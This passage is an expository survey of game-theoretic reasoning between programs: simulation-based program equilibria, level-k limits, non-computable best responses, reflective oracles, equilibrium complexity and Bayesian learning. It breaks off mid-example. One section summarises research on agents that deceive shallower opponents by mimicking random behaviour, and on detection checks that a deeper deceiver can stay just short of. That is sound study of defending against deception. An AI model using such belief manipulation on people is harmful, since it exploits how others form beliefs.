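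If all the programs share one list, they can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. They cannot sustain some of these payoffs if each program has its own list.

Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who can split 30 gold pieces equally. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. With a shared list, the equal split is an equilibrium. With separate lists, the first pirate can defect three quarters of the time so that each of the others notices, independently, only three quarters of the time. If they respond by hiring a lawyer, they will often fail to do so together. The first pirate then averages 10.75, or 10.66 if they respond by defecting, and both are more than the 10 from an equal split.

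Other ways of simulating can do better in some games. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. Money she sends doubles, and Bob can be greedy and keep all $6 or be fair and return $4. If Ann simulates Bob once and sends the money when he is fair, and Bob is greedy with probability g, he earns (1 − g)(2 + 4g) on average, which is more than 2 for any g between 0 and 1/2. If she simulates him twice and requires him to be fair both times, he earns (1 − g)²(2 + 4g) on average, which is never more than 2. Both programs finish because Bob's doesn't simulate anyone. Two programs that use the time-step method with separate lists can't sustain this exchange.

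Programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain the pirates' equal split without a shared list. A program's time step is in effect the depth of its longest chain of simulations, and only programs at a later step can detect a defection that starts at a given step. The first pirate could defect from the latest step that she reaches at least three quarters of the time. To deter her, the second pirate has to be at a later step at least three quarters of the time. But he could defect from that later step on, and to deter him she would have to be at a still later step at least three quarters of the time. This is impossible, because her original step was the latest she reaches that often. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain when the programs have no shared source of randomness.

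## Opponents who reason more deeply than the model allows

In a finite belief hierarchy, such as a level-k model, a cognitive hierarchy or a finitely nested I-POMDP, an agent considers only opponents at lower levels than its own. This limitation is much like that of the pirates' programs. If the real opponent reasons as deeply as the agent or more deeply, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to the correct model, and the opponent may be able to exploit this.

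### Why an agent can't recognise an equal

An agent's level is one more than the highest level among its models of others. Suppose Ann and Bob are both at level 2, so each considers only opponents at levels 0 and 1. If a designer adds the real Bob to Ann's models, she moves up to level 3, but Bob's models still don't include her. If the designer then adds her to Bob's models, he moves up to level 4, and Ann's model of him at level 2 is no longer correct. An agent can correctly model only agents at lower levels, so Ann and Bob can't both have correct models of each other.

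Bayesian updating can't raise the missing model's probability above zero, so the probability goes to whichever listed model fits best, even if it fits badly. Suppose Ann plays matching pennies and starts with two equally likely models of Bob. In one he is equally likely to show heads or tails, and in the other he shows heads 80% of the time. The real Bob reasons more deeply and shows tails eight times in a row. Each tail multiplies the odds in favor of the 50/50 model by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so Ann ends up 99.9% sure that he is choosing at random, even though a 50/50 player would show eight tails in a row with probability only 1/256. Bayes' rule only compares the listed models, so it can't show that all of them are wrong.

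Leaving out the opponent's true model does no harm if one of the models the player considers predicts the same behaviour. In the stag hunt, for example, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice, so a level-2 player predicts a level-5 partner correctly.

### Strategies with no computable best response

A more general limit would still apply even if a designer dropped the levels and let Ann consider every program that Bob might be running. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi write that an agent whose behaviour is computable may act suboptimally when it interacts with others. They credit the game theorist Ken Binmore with pointing this out in 1990, and John Nachbar and William Zame with proving it.

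When players are finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory, every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can play. An automaton may not be powerful enough to find that response, but a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory, always can. Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that making the players Turing machines doesn't solve this problem. In a large class of repeated games where later payoffs count for less, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

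Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) explain in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* that a best response to these strategies exists, but that no program can carry it out. The strategies also belong to subgame-perfect equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that remain a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. A self-interested player could therefore have a reason to use one.

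A simplified game shows how such a strategy works. All possible programs are numbered. In round n, Ann chooses left or right, and both choices give her the same immediate payoff. Bob treats "left" as a prediction that program n will output 0 when given its own number as input, and "right" as a prediction that it will output something else. In every round, he runs each program from the rounds so far for a few more steps. When a program finishes and Ann's prediction about it was wrong, he lowers her next payoff. If a program never finishes, neither prediction about it lowers her payoff.

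Bob's strategy is computable because he runs only finitely many steps in each round. Ann's best response is to predict correctly for every program that finishes. If a program could do this, someone could write another program, number m, that takes a number n, simulates the game up to round n, and outputs 1 if Ann chooses left and 0 if she chooses right. In round m, Ann predicts what program m does when given m, and the program does the opposite. Her prediction is therefore wrong, so no program can play her best response. Two programs that play matching pennies lead to the same contradiction.

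But Ann's loss may be tiny. When later payoffs count for less, a program that stores the right answers for the first thousand rounds can come very close to the optimum. Such a program exists for any number of rounds, but no general method can produce all of them. The approximation fails if players care only about their long-run average payoff, which no finite number of rounds affects. For that case, Dargaj and Simonsen cite Fortnow and Whang, who found a fast strategy in the prisoner's dilemma to which no computable response is even approximately optimal.

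Dargaj and Simonsen also work out which games have this problem when players care about long-run averages and don't randomise. It arises whenever some player's highest possible payoff exceeds the most they can get against the opponent's most damaging move. Matching pennies doesn't have this problem, because Ann can win a penny whatever Bob shows. If she knows his program, she can run it to find his next choice and match it. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the next move isn't enough, since Ann also has to work out how her own move will affect Bob's later moves. Their follow-up, *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022), gives the first exact conditions for the problem in games where later payoffs count for less.

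These theorems show that in many repeated games no computable agent, however long its list of models, can respond optimally to every computable opponent. They don't imply that a level-2 agent loses to a level-3 agent.

### What a deeper player can gain

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulated a player who exploits how a shallower opponent updates its beliefs. In each of the 12 rounds of their ultimatum game, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, which must be a multiple of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise both get nothing for that round.

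Alon and colleagues put the simplest senders at level −1. One type makes random offers. The others, called threshold senders, want to keep at least 0.1 or at least 0.5 of the money. They open with an offer close to zero and raise it after a rejection. The receiver, at level 0, considers only these types. If it thinks the sender has a threshold, it rejects low offers to push the next ones up. If it thinks the offers are random, it accepts all of them, because rejecting them achieves nothing.

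A level-1 sender models this receiver and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make. Suppose the receiver starts with equal probabilities for the three types, and threshold senders follow the quantal best response with λ = 10. A threshold sender would then open with an offer of 0.5 only 0.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a random sender, so that offer raises the receiver's probability that the sender is random from 33% to 91%. The level-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver can't rule out a random sender after any run of low offers, because a random sender makes every offer equally often.

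In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout the game that the sender was random. The level-1 sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its own threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5.

Alon and colleagues also simulated a zero-sum game with 12 rounds. Chance picks one of two payoff tables at the start, and only the row player may learn which. The entries are the row player's payoffs, which the column player has to pay:

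| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players see each other's choices but learn their payoffs only at the end. An informed row player at level −1 expects the column player to choose at random, and so picks Top in game 1, which earns 2 on average, and Bottom in game 2. A level-0 column player infers from these choices which game is being played and picks the column where it loses nothing. In game 1, a level-1 row player opens with Bottom so that the column player will infer game 2. The column player then picks Left and loses 4. The gap between the two players' payoffs averaged 7 points, out of a maximum of 8 in one round.

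A level-2 column player expects this bluff. In game 1, it answers Bottom with Right and wins 2 per round. The level-1 row player has no model of an opponent who sees through the bluff, so it attributes these choices to random error and keeps losing.

### Checking whether any model fits

A shallow agent can't work out what a deeper opponent is doing, but it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit its models. Alon and colleagues have the agent test each model against the opponent's actual behaviour, whereas Bayesian updating only tests the models against one another. Albrecht and Stone list this kind of hypothesis testing among the methods for modelling other agents.

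In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many games with each type of sender and makes two comparisons:

- It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and checks whether the result is about as compact as the simulated sequences. Repetitive offers compress more than random ones.
- It checks whether its total payoff so far falls within the range that the simulations produced.

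If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the receiver rejects every further offer. This hurts both players. But a sender who reasons more deeply than the receiver can simulate the receiver and predict the rejections, so the threat works best when the sender understands it.

With this check, the level-1 sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers more and leave the receiver a more plausible total. The ratio of the sender's total payoff to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. This ratio measures equality, not the receiver's gain. For example, if the sender gets 9 and the receiver 3 without the check, but they get 3 and 2 with it because the game breaks down early, the ratio halves even though the receiver is worse off. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two tests. Against the sender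 with a threshold of 0.1, some combinations reduced the receiver's payoff only slightly, while others cut it by more than half. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 refused to take part unless the tests were lenient.

False alarms also reduce the receiver's payoff. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver who wrongly stops accepting after four rounds gives up about 4 of the 6 units available. The threat can't change a random sender's behaviour. The strict settings that constrained the deceiver most also set off the most false alarms with random senders, and no single setting was best against every sender.

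In the zero-sum game, the agent has a safer fallback, the row with the best worst case. When a level-1 row player in game 1 notices that the column player isn't behaving like any level-0 player, it switches to Top, which can't lose. The level-2 column player then switches to Middle, and both get zero, whereas the row player had been losing 2 per round. If the row player is mistaken and its opponent really is level-0, it gives up the chance to win up to 4 per round by bluffing.

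A mismatch doesn't prove deception, because the opponent may make mistakes, have unexpected preferences or be more generous than the model predicts. Alon and colleagues' agents consider only the level immediately below their own, so even a shallower opponent could set off the alarm. A deeper opponent can also predict exactly when the alarm will go off and stay just short of it, so the check limits how much such an opponent can take but doesn't stop the deception.

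### Whether depth pays

Alon and colleagues' senders profit because they know exactly how the receiver learns and chooses. A player with less information can also lose by overestimating how deeply the opponent reasons.

Suppose a level-3 player meets a level-1 player in rock–paper–scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If level 0 always plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock. The level-3 player is certain that the opponent will play scissors, but the opponent plays paper and wins, whereas a level-2 player would have beaten the same opponent.

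The next table shows how players at different levels do against level-1 opponents in this game, in Alaoui and Penta's token-request game with a bonus of 20, and in a large-group guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average.

| Player's level | Rock–paper–scissors | Tokens received | Distance from the target guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29 | 11.1 |
| 2 | +1 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 17 | 7.4 |
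| 4 | 0 | 16 | 12.3 |

In the request game, a player who reasons one step too far earns 21 fewer tokens. In the guessing game, a level-3 player still beats the level-1 players, but a level-4 player guesses so low that the level-1 players win.

The level-3 player makes its mistake in rock–paper–scissors because it is certain about the opponent. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-3 player expects paper with probability 0.72 and rock with probability 0.28, so it plays scissors and beats the level-1 player. In a repeated game, a deeper player who starts out wrong can also correct the error, provided it gives level 1 some probability. A level-1 player who underestimates a level-3 opponent can't, because it doesn't consider level-3 opponents possible.

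de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents who learn during play how deeply to reason. They call the levels orders of theory of mind. An order-0 agent predicts the opponent's next action from past ones. An order-1 agent also predicts what an order-0 opponent would do in the opponent's place, and each further order adds another prediction.

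The agent has a confidence between 0 and 1 in each order of theory of mind above 0. A correct prediction moves the confidence a fraction of the way to 1, called the learning speed, and a wrong one moves it the same fraction of the way to 0. With a learning speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 or falls to 0.36. Confidence in a higher order rises only if the lower orders' predictions of the opponent's action were wrong. This rule makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent. Agents several orders above their opponents did about as well as agents one order above, so they avoided the level-3 player's mistake.

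The agents played four zero-sum games, three of which were versions of rock–paper–scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5, uses each once, and wins a round by playing the higher token. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means neither player has an advantage.

| Match | Rock–paper–scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | Order 1 wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Order 1 wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
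| Order 2 against order 1 | Order 2 wins by slightly less | Order 2 wins if its learning speed is above 0.12, by 0.13 less on average |
| Order 3 against order 2 | Order 3 has a small advantage, but a fast learner can lose to a slow one | Order 3 scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Order 4 against order 3 | The faster learner wins | Usually a tie |

Rock–paper–scissors has only three actions, so only three predictions are possible, which might explain why the higher orders did poorly. de Weerd and colleagues tested this with a five-action version in which each action loses to exactly one other. Order 3 still had only a small advantage, and order 4 had none over order 3. In another five-action version, each action loses to two others, so opponents were harder to predict. Theory of mind helped less there, and slow-learning order-2 agents lost to order-1 agents.

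There is also some evidence from outside these simulations. The program that won the first international rock–paper–scissors programming competition, in 2000, looked for patterns in its opponent's play and allowed for the opponent doing the same. Programs that chose at random couldn't lose on average, but they only got middling scores.

The most useful depth varies with the setting. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) again found that orders 1 and 2 helped in a trading game and that higher orders added less. *Negotiating with other minds* (Verbrugge, Verheij and de Weerd, 2017) found that order 1 helped little and order 2 helped a great deal when agents negotiated without knowing each other's goals. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) found that theory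 of mind brought little benefit in a highly predictable environment and more in one with many changing features. In a predictable environment, an agent can learn from experience what others do without reasoning about why they do it.

The scores in the zero-sum games don't account for computation. An advantage as small as order 3's would rarely justify adding a level to an I-POMDP, because each level multiplies the planning work.

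## Reflective oracles

Ann and Bob can't both have correct models of each other, however many levels a designer adds, because each would need a higher level than the other. A reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the oracle, removes the need for levels. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that programs with access to such an oracle can all respond optimally to each other, and that they then play a Nash equilibrium.

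More computing power would not have this effect. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program will finish, would let Ann's program predict any ordinary program. But Fallenstein and colleagues point out that Ann's program could not in general predict Bob's if his had a halting oracle too, so the regress would start again at a higher level of computing power.

### Programs that can query an oracle

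The programs here can flip coins, and each one outputs 1, outputs 0 or runs forever. A program can also send the oracle a query, made up of a description of some program M and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle answers yes or no to whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, and its answer may be random. M may also query the same oracle.

The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

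- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer or randomise.

If M always finishes, the oracle has this freedom only when M outputs 1 with probability exactly p. It has more freedom if M might run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, but can give either answer in between.

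*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these rules. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) follows a stricter version from Wyeth and colleagues, in which every program has a single cut-off q. The oracle answers yes below q and no above it, and can randomise only at q. In the example, q could be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 would amount to dividing the missing 20% equally between the two outputs.

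A program can find q by asking about p = 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow q down to a range of less than 0.001. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for multi-agent learning, explains that the search still closes in on q even if a query hits it exactly and gets a random answer. The oracle's consistency depends on the fact that the search can never confirm that q is *exactly* 0.5.

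### A program that does the opposite

An obvious way to attack such an oracle is to write a program that asks which output it is likelier to give and then gives the other. Call this program L. It asks whether L outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. (Programmers have a standard technique for giving a program its own description.)

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require the oracle to answer yes every time, and x would be 1. If x is above 1/2, the rules require it to answer no every time, and x would be 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent. L then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may randomise.

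An oracle that couldn't randomise would have no consistent answer to this query. Yes and no are equally likely only because the threshold in L's query is 1/2. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, so that L would output 1 exactly 30% of the time.

### Matching pennies through the oracle

Suppose Ann and Bob are now programs with access to the same reflective oracle, and an output of 1 means heads. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Ann has to work out whether heads is worth more to her than tails, but she would never finish if she simulated Bob while he simulated her.

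Instead, she writes a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is the better choice. Ann sends the oracle a description of the comparison program instead of running it. She asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Bob does the same with his own payoffs. Each player's program stops after one query, so neither loops, even though each comparison program refers to the other player.

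Let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob show heads. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so her comparison program outputs 1 with probability b. Bob wants the coins to differ, so his program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

If b is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes to Ann, so she always shows heads. It must then answer no to Bob, so he always shows tails and b is 0, which is a contradiction. If b is below 1/2, Ann always shows tails and Bob always shows heads, so b is 1, which is also a contradiction. So b is 1/2. The same reasoning gives a = 1/2, so the players are at the mixed equilibrium.

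The oracle, not an instruction in Ann's program, makes her show heads half the time, because no other odds would make the oracle's answers consistent. The odds depend on the payoffs. If a match on tails gave Ann and Bob 0.5 each, with the other payoffs as before, the oracle would have to answer yes to each of them one third of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that when several agents of this kind play a game, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules for their queries. An agent with more than two options compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on.

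The agents also have the drawbacks of Nash equilibrium. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma from Oesterheld's work on simulation, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1 and an output of 1 meaning "cooperate". Each comparison program outputs 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, whatever the other player does, so the oracle answers no and both players defect. They defect even if their programs are identical, because each compares its own options while holding the other's choice fixed.

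### Best responses that ordinary programs can't play

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents need only a program that describes the world, whereas game theorists usually begin with a list of players. Other agents can be part of the program, just as rocks or clouds can. Leike and colleagues extend this to games with many moves and prove that in any environment that a program with the oracle can describe, some program with the oracle acts optimally.

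Ordinary programs don't have this property. In the earlier game where Ann had to predict the output of every numbered program, no ordinary program could play her best response. With a reflective oracle, she can ask for each program's output. The answer is correct for every program that finishes, and Bob never penalises her for the others. The earlier contradiction doesn't arise, because it relied on a program that simulated Ann and did the opposite, and an ordinary program can't simulate an agent who uses the oracle.

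### Why a reflective oracle exists

L is only one of infinitely many programs that could cause trouble, and the oracle has to deal with all of them at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Nash used for equilibria. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Write down two infinite tables. The answer table gives the probability of a yes to every query. The forecast table gives, for every program, a probability that it outputs 1. The entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1.
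2. Revise the answer table using the forecasts. The new answer to a query about M and p is yes if M's forecast is above p and no if it is below. If they are equal, any probability of yes is allowed.
3. Revise the forecast table by running every program for one step. If a program flips a fair coin, its new forecast is the average of the forecasts for the two situations that could follow. If it queries the oracle, the answer table supplies the weights. If it stops, its forecast is its output.
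4. Look for a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted revisions. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists if any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted and the revisions have no sudden gaps. The freedom in step 2 ensures this. Without it, an answer would jump from no to yes as a forecast passed p.
5. Check that the answers in this pair follow the rules. Each forecast agrees with the forecasts one step later, and therefore with those a million steps later. So M's forecast is at least the probability that M ever outputs 1, and at most the probability that it never outputs 0. The answers based on such forecasts are the ones that the rules allow.

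For L, the tables reduce to two numbers, the probability x of a yes and the forecast y. If we treat L as taking a single step, a revision replaces y with 1 − x, and replaces x with 1 if y is above 1/2 or with 0 if y is below 1/2. Starting from (x, y) = (0, 0), the pair goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). Best responses in matching pennies follow the same kind of four-step loop. Repeated revision from (0, 0) never reaches the fixed point, x = y = 1/2.

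### Turning queries into a game

Agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to derive oracle answers from Nash equilibria. Given a finite list of queries about programs that query the oracle only about each other, and only a limited number of times, they construct an ordinary game in which every equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers to the whole list.

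For L, the game has three players, who each say yes or no:

- The answerer gets the probability that L outputs 1 for saying yes, and 1/2 for saying no. This rewards the answer that the rules require.
- The copier's choice stands in for the oracle's answer when L sends its query. The answerer can't do this too, because then the answerer's choice would change the very probability it was meant to judge.
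- The checker gets 1 for agreeing with the answerer when the copier disagrees with both. The copier gets 1 for agreeing with the checker.

If the copier and the answerer said yes at different rates, the checker could exploit the difference, so in equilibrium the two say yes equally often. The answerer then gets 1 − x for saying yes and 1/2 for saying no, so x = 1/2 is again the only solution. Longer lists of queries need more players, but any method for finding equilibria will also answer the queries.

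### Approximating the oracle

The proof by Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues describe a search that finds it in the limit. The search first numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it fills in answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks for broken rules, such as a program that has already output 1 with a probability above p although the answer filled in is no. If the answers pass, the search moves on to stage k + 1, where it adds a query and can adjust the old answers only slightly. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries different answers.

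A reflective oracle exists, so at least one path through the search never fails. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search returns to it only a finite number of times, and every answer eventually stops changing. The number of possible tables can still be very large, and it already exceeds 10^30 at stage 10.

This makes the oracle limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses converge to the right answers, but there is no way to know how close the current guess is. For example, suppose a program runs for a million steps and then outputs 0. Until about the millionth stage, the search could be relying on a table that lists the program's output as 1. It would then have to discard that answer and everything based on it.

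No program can approximate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within a known margin of error, even one as wide as 1/3, so a cleverer search wouldn't solve this. Suppose a program could calculate any of these probabilities to within 1/3. Then we could write a program D that calculates the probability of a yes to the question "does D output 1 with a probability above 1/2?", outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and outputs 1 otherwise. D never randomises, so the oracle has to answer yes every time or no every time, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which. D then does the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. L caused no contradiction because it used only one random answer, whereas D calculates the probability of a yes.

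Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Its answers about programs that run forever can be arbitrary, so they can't be used to identify those programs.

### One oracle for everyone

In all these results, the agents consult the same oracle. Agents with different oracles can fail to coordinate even in the friendly version of matching pennies, where both players win if their coins match. Three sets of answers are consistent in that game, each belonging to a different reflective oracle: both players always show heads, both always show tails, or both show heads half the time. If Ann's oracle has them both showing heads and Bob's has them both showing tails, their coins never match. Both oracles are still reflective, because each is right about programs that consult it. But Ann's oracle describes a Bob who consults the same oracle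 as she does, while the real Bob consults a different one.

Players who consult the same oracle share only its probabilities. The oracle draws a fresh random answer for each query, so two players who each show heads half the time match only half the time. Cooper and colleagues' programs, by contrast, could coordinate using a shared list of random numbers.

Ann and Bob could each try to approximate the oracle with Leike and colleagues' search, but they would have to agree in advance on the order of the queries and which tables to try first. They would also have to stop at the same stage, because one more stage might overturn an earlier answer.

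Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. It resembles Harsanyi's assumption that all players start from one known distribution, and strangers are no more likely to share an oracle than to share that distribution. They see a better case for a shared oracle when an agent predicts its own future choices, since it can sensibly use one oracle for both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

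### The oracle chooses the equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. In the two-player stag hunt where a hare is worth 0.4, agents running the same programs play differently under three different oracles. Under one, both hunt the stag and get 1 each. Under another, both hunt hares and get 0.4 each. Under a third, each hunts the stag 40% of the time and gets 0.4 on average.

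In level-k models, the level-0 rule determines which outcome the model predicts in the stag hunt, but a modeller has to state that rule, and experimenters can compare it with what people do. With a reflective oracle, the equivalent choice is contained in the oracle's answers to infinitely many queries. Saying only that the agents share a reflective oracle is not enough to predict what they will do in the stag hunt.

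Reflective oracles can also differ widely. An oracle can assign any cut-off to a program that runs forever, so its answers about such programs can contain any information. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution over sequences of outputs, some reflective oracle lets a program compute that distribution. Many of these oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

A designer who wants the oracle that selects the best equilibrium faces a hard computational problem. Finding the equilibrium with the highest payoff for one player, or the highest total payoff, is NP-hard even in two-player games, according to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008). This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

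### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

Finding any one equilibrium is probably easier than that, but still seems hard. In a two-player game with a finite table of payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that are all guaranteed to have a solution for the same underlying reason.

The standard example is a huge network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes the arrows at any point. The searcher gets one point where a path starts and has to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, because the path from the given start has to end somewhere. The network is finite, and the path can't revisit a point, since that would require a second arrow into it (or a first, if it is the starting point). But if the points have labels of 100 binary digits, the path could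 be up to about 10^30 steps long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every network.

A problem is in PPAD if a computer can quickly translate it into a search of this kind. It is complete for PPAD if it is also one of the hardest problems in the class (Goldberg, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, 2011). Finding equilibria is complete for PPAD, so a fast method for it would let us solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Computer scientists needed a separate class because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes (*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011).

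Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved completeness for games with four players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes how others soon extended the result to three players and explains why the two-player case was harder. Chen and Deng then proved it for two players. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), they did so by designing games in which every equilibrium carries out the calculations that define a network of arrows.

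Finding a close approximation is also hard. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) restates the result that, in games with r options per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies from which no player can gain more than 1/r by changing. Fast methods exist for much rougher approximations. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites one by Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis that limits the possible gain to about one third, and a later one that does better.

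These results are about the hardest games. Standard methods quickly find an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies. Also, no one has proved that PPAD problems are hard. They would all be easy if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most researchers doubt this, but the question is open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains.

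Imitating a reflective oracle is also computationally hard. With a reflective oracle, one could approximate an equilibrium of a two-player game by letting two agents play it many times and counting their choices. A program that could quickly imitate the oracle on just the queries in that game could therefore quickly solve a PPAD-complete problem. Level-k reasoning avoids this difficulty because, in a game where each player has 1,000 options, every level above the first only has to compare 1,000 payoffs.

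The problem can be easier if we ask only for a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium. A trusted device sends the players private suggestions, which can depend on each other, and no player gains by ignoring theirs. A computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly when the payoffs fit in a table. But in polytope games, where linear constraints describe each player's strategies, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2026) proves that even approximating one in these games is PPAD-complete.

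## Bayesian learners whose beliefs include each other

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents reach a Nash equilibrium because each has a program that describes the other. Agents without such a description have to learn about each other during play. Two Bayesian learners are guaranteed to learn to predict each other only if each one's prior gives some probability to the other's actual strategy, which is itself that of a learner responding optimally. This property is called the grain of truth. Game theorists took more than twenty years to find a broad set of strategies that has it.

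### How learning can lead to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat the same game forever. The players know their own payoffs but not necessarily each other's, see everyone's past actions, and choose a best response to what they believe about the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict one another. For any ε above zero, they eventually play almost exactly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, though this may take longer for a smaller ε.

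A small prior probability is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1/1,000 to Bob always showing heads and 999/1,000 to him flipping a fair coin. If he shows heads every round, she thinks it slightly more likely than not after 10 rounds that he always will, and is 99.9% sure after 20.

Ann's total forecasting error is also limited. If Bob's true strategy has prior probability w, Ann's prior gives any sequence of his moves at least w times its true probability. She can't keep making bad forecasts, because each one tends to lower the ratio of her probability to the true one, and that ratio can't fall below w. In a game with two actions, her squared forecasting errors over the infinite game add up to at most ½ ln(1/w) on average. With w = 1/1,000, her forecasts are off by 0.1 or more in at most 345 rounds on average.

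But Ann learns only about situations that arise. Suppose she and Bob both defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma because each is convinced that the other always will. Bob might have cooperated if she had done so first, but she never finds out. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion is therefore about how the players act, not about their full strategies. Their proof constructs an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play, using the players' beliefs to specify what would happen in situations that never arise.

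### A prisoner's dilemma in which the beliefs fit

Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper in which the grain of truth is easy to arrange. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only grim-trigger strategies, which defect forever once anyone has defected. One strategy defects unprovoked in round 1, another in round 2, and so on, and one never does.

Ann's best response to any belief of this kind is also a grim-trigger strategy. Once someone has defected, she is certain that Bob will defect forever, so she should too. Until then, she only has to decide when to defect first. So whatever priors the players choose, each one's best response is a strategy that the other considered possible.

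Different priors can lead to opposite results, though. Take the payoffs from Oesterheld's example, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

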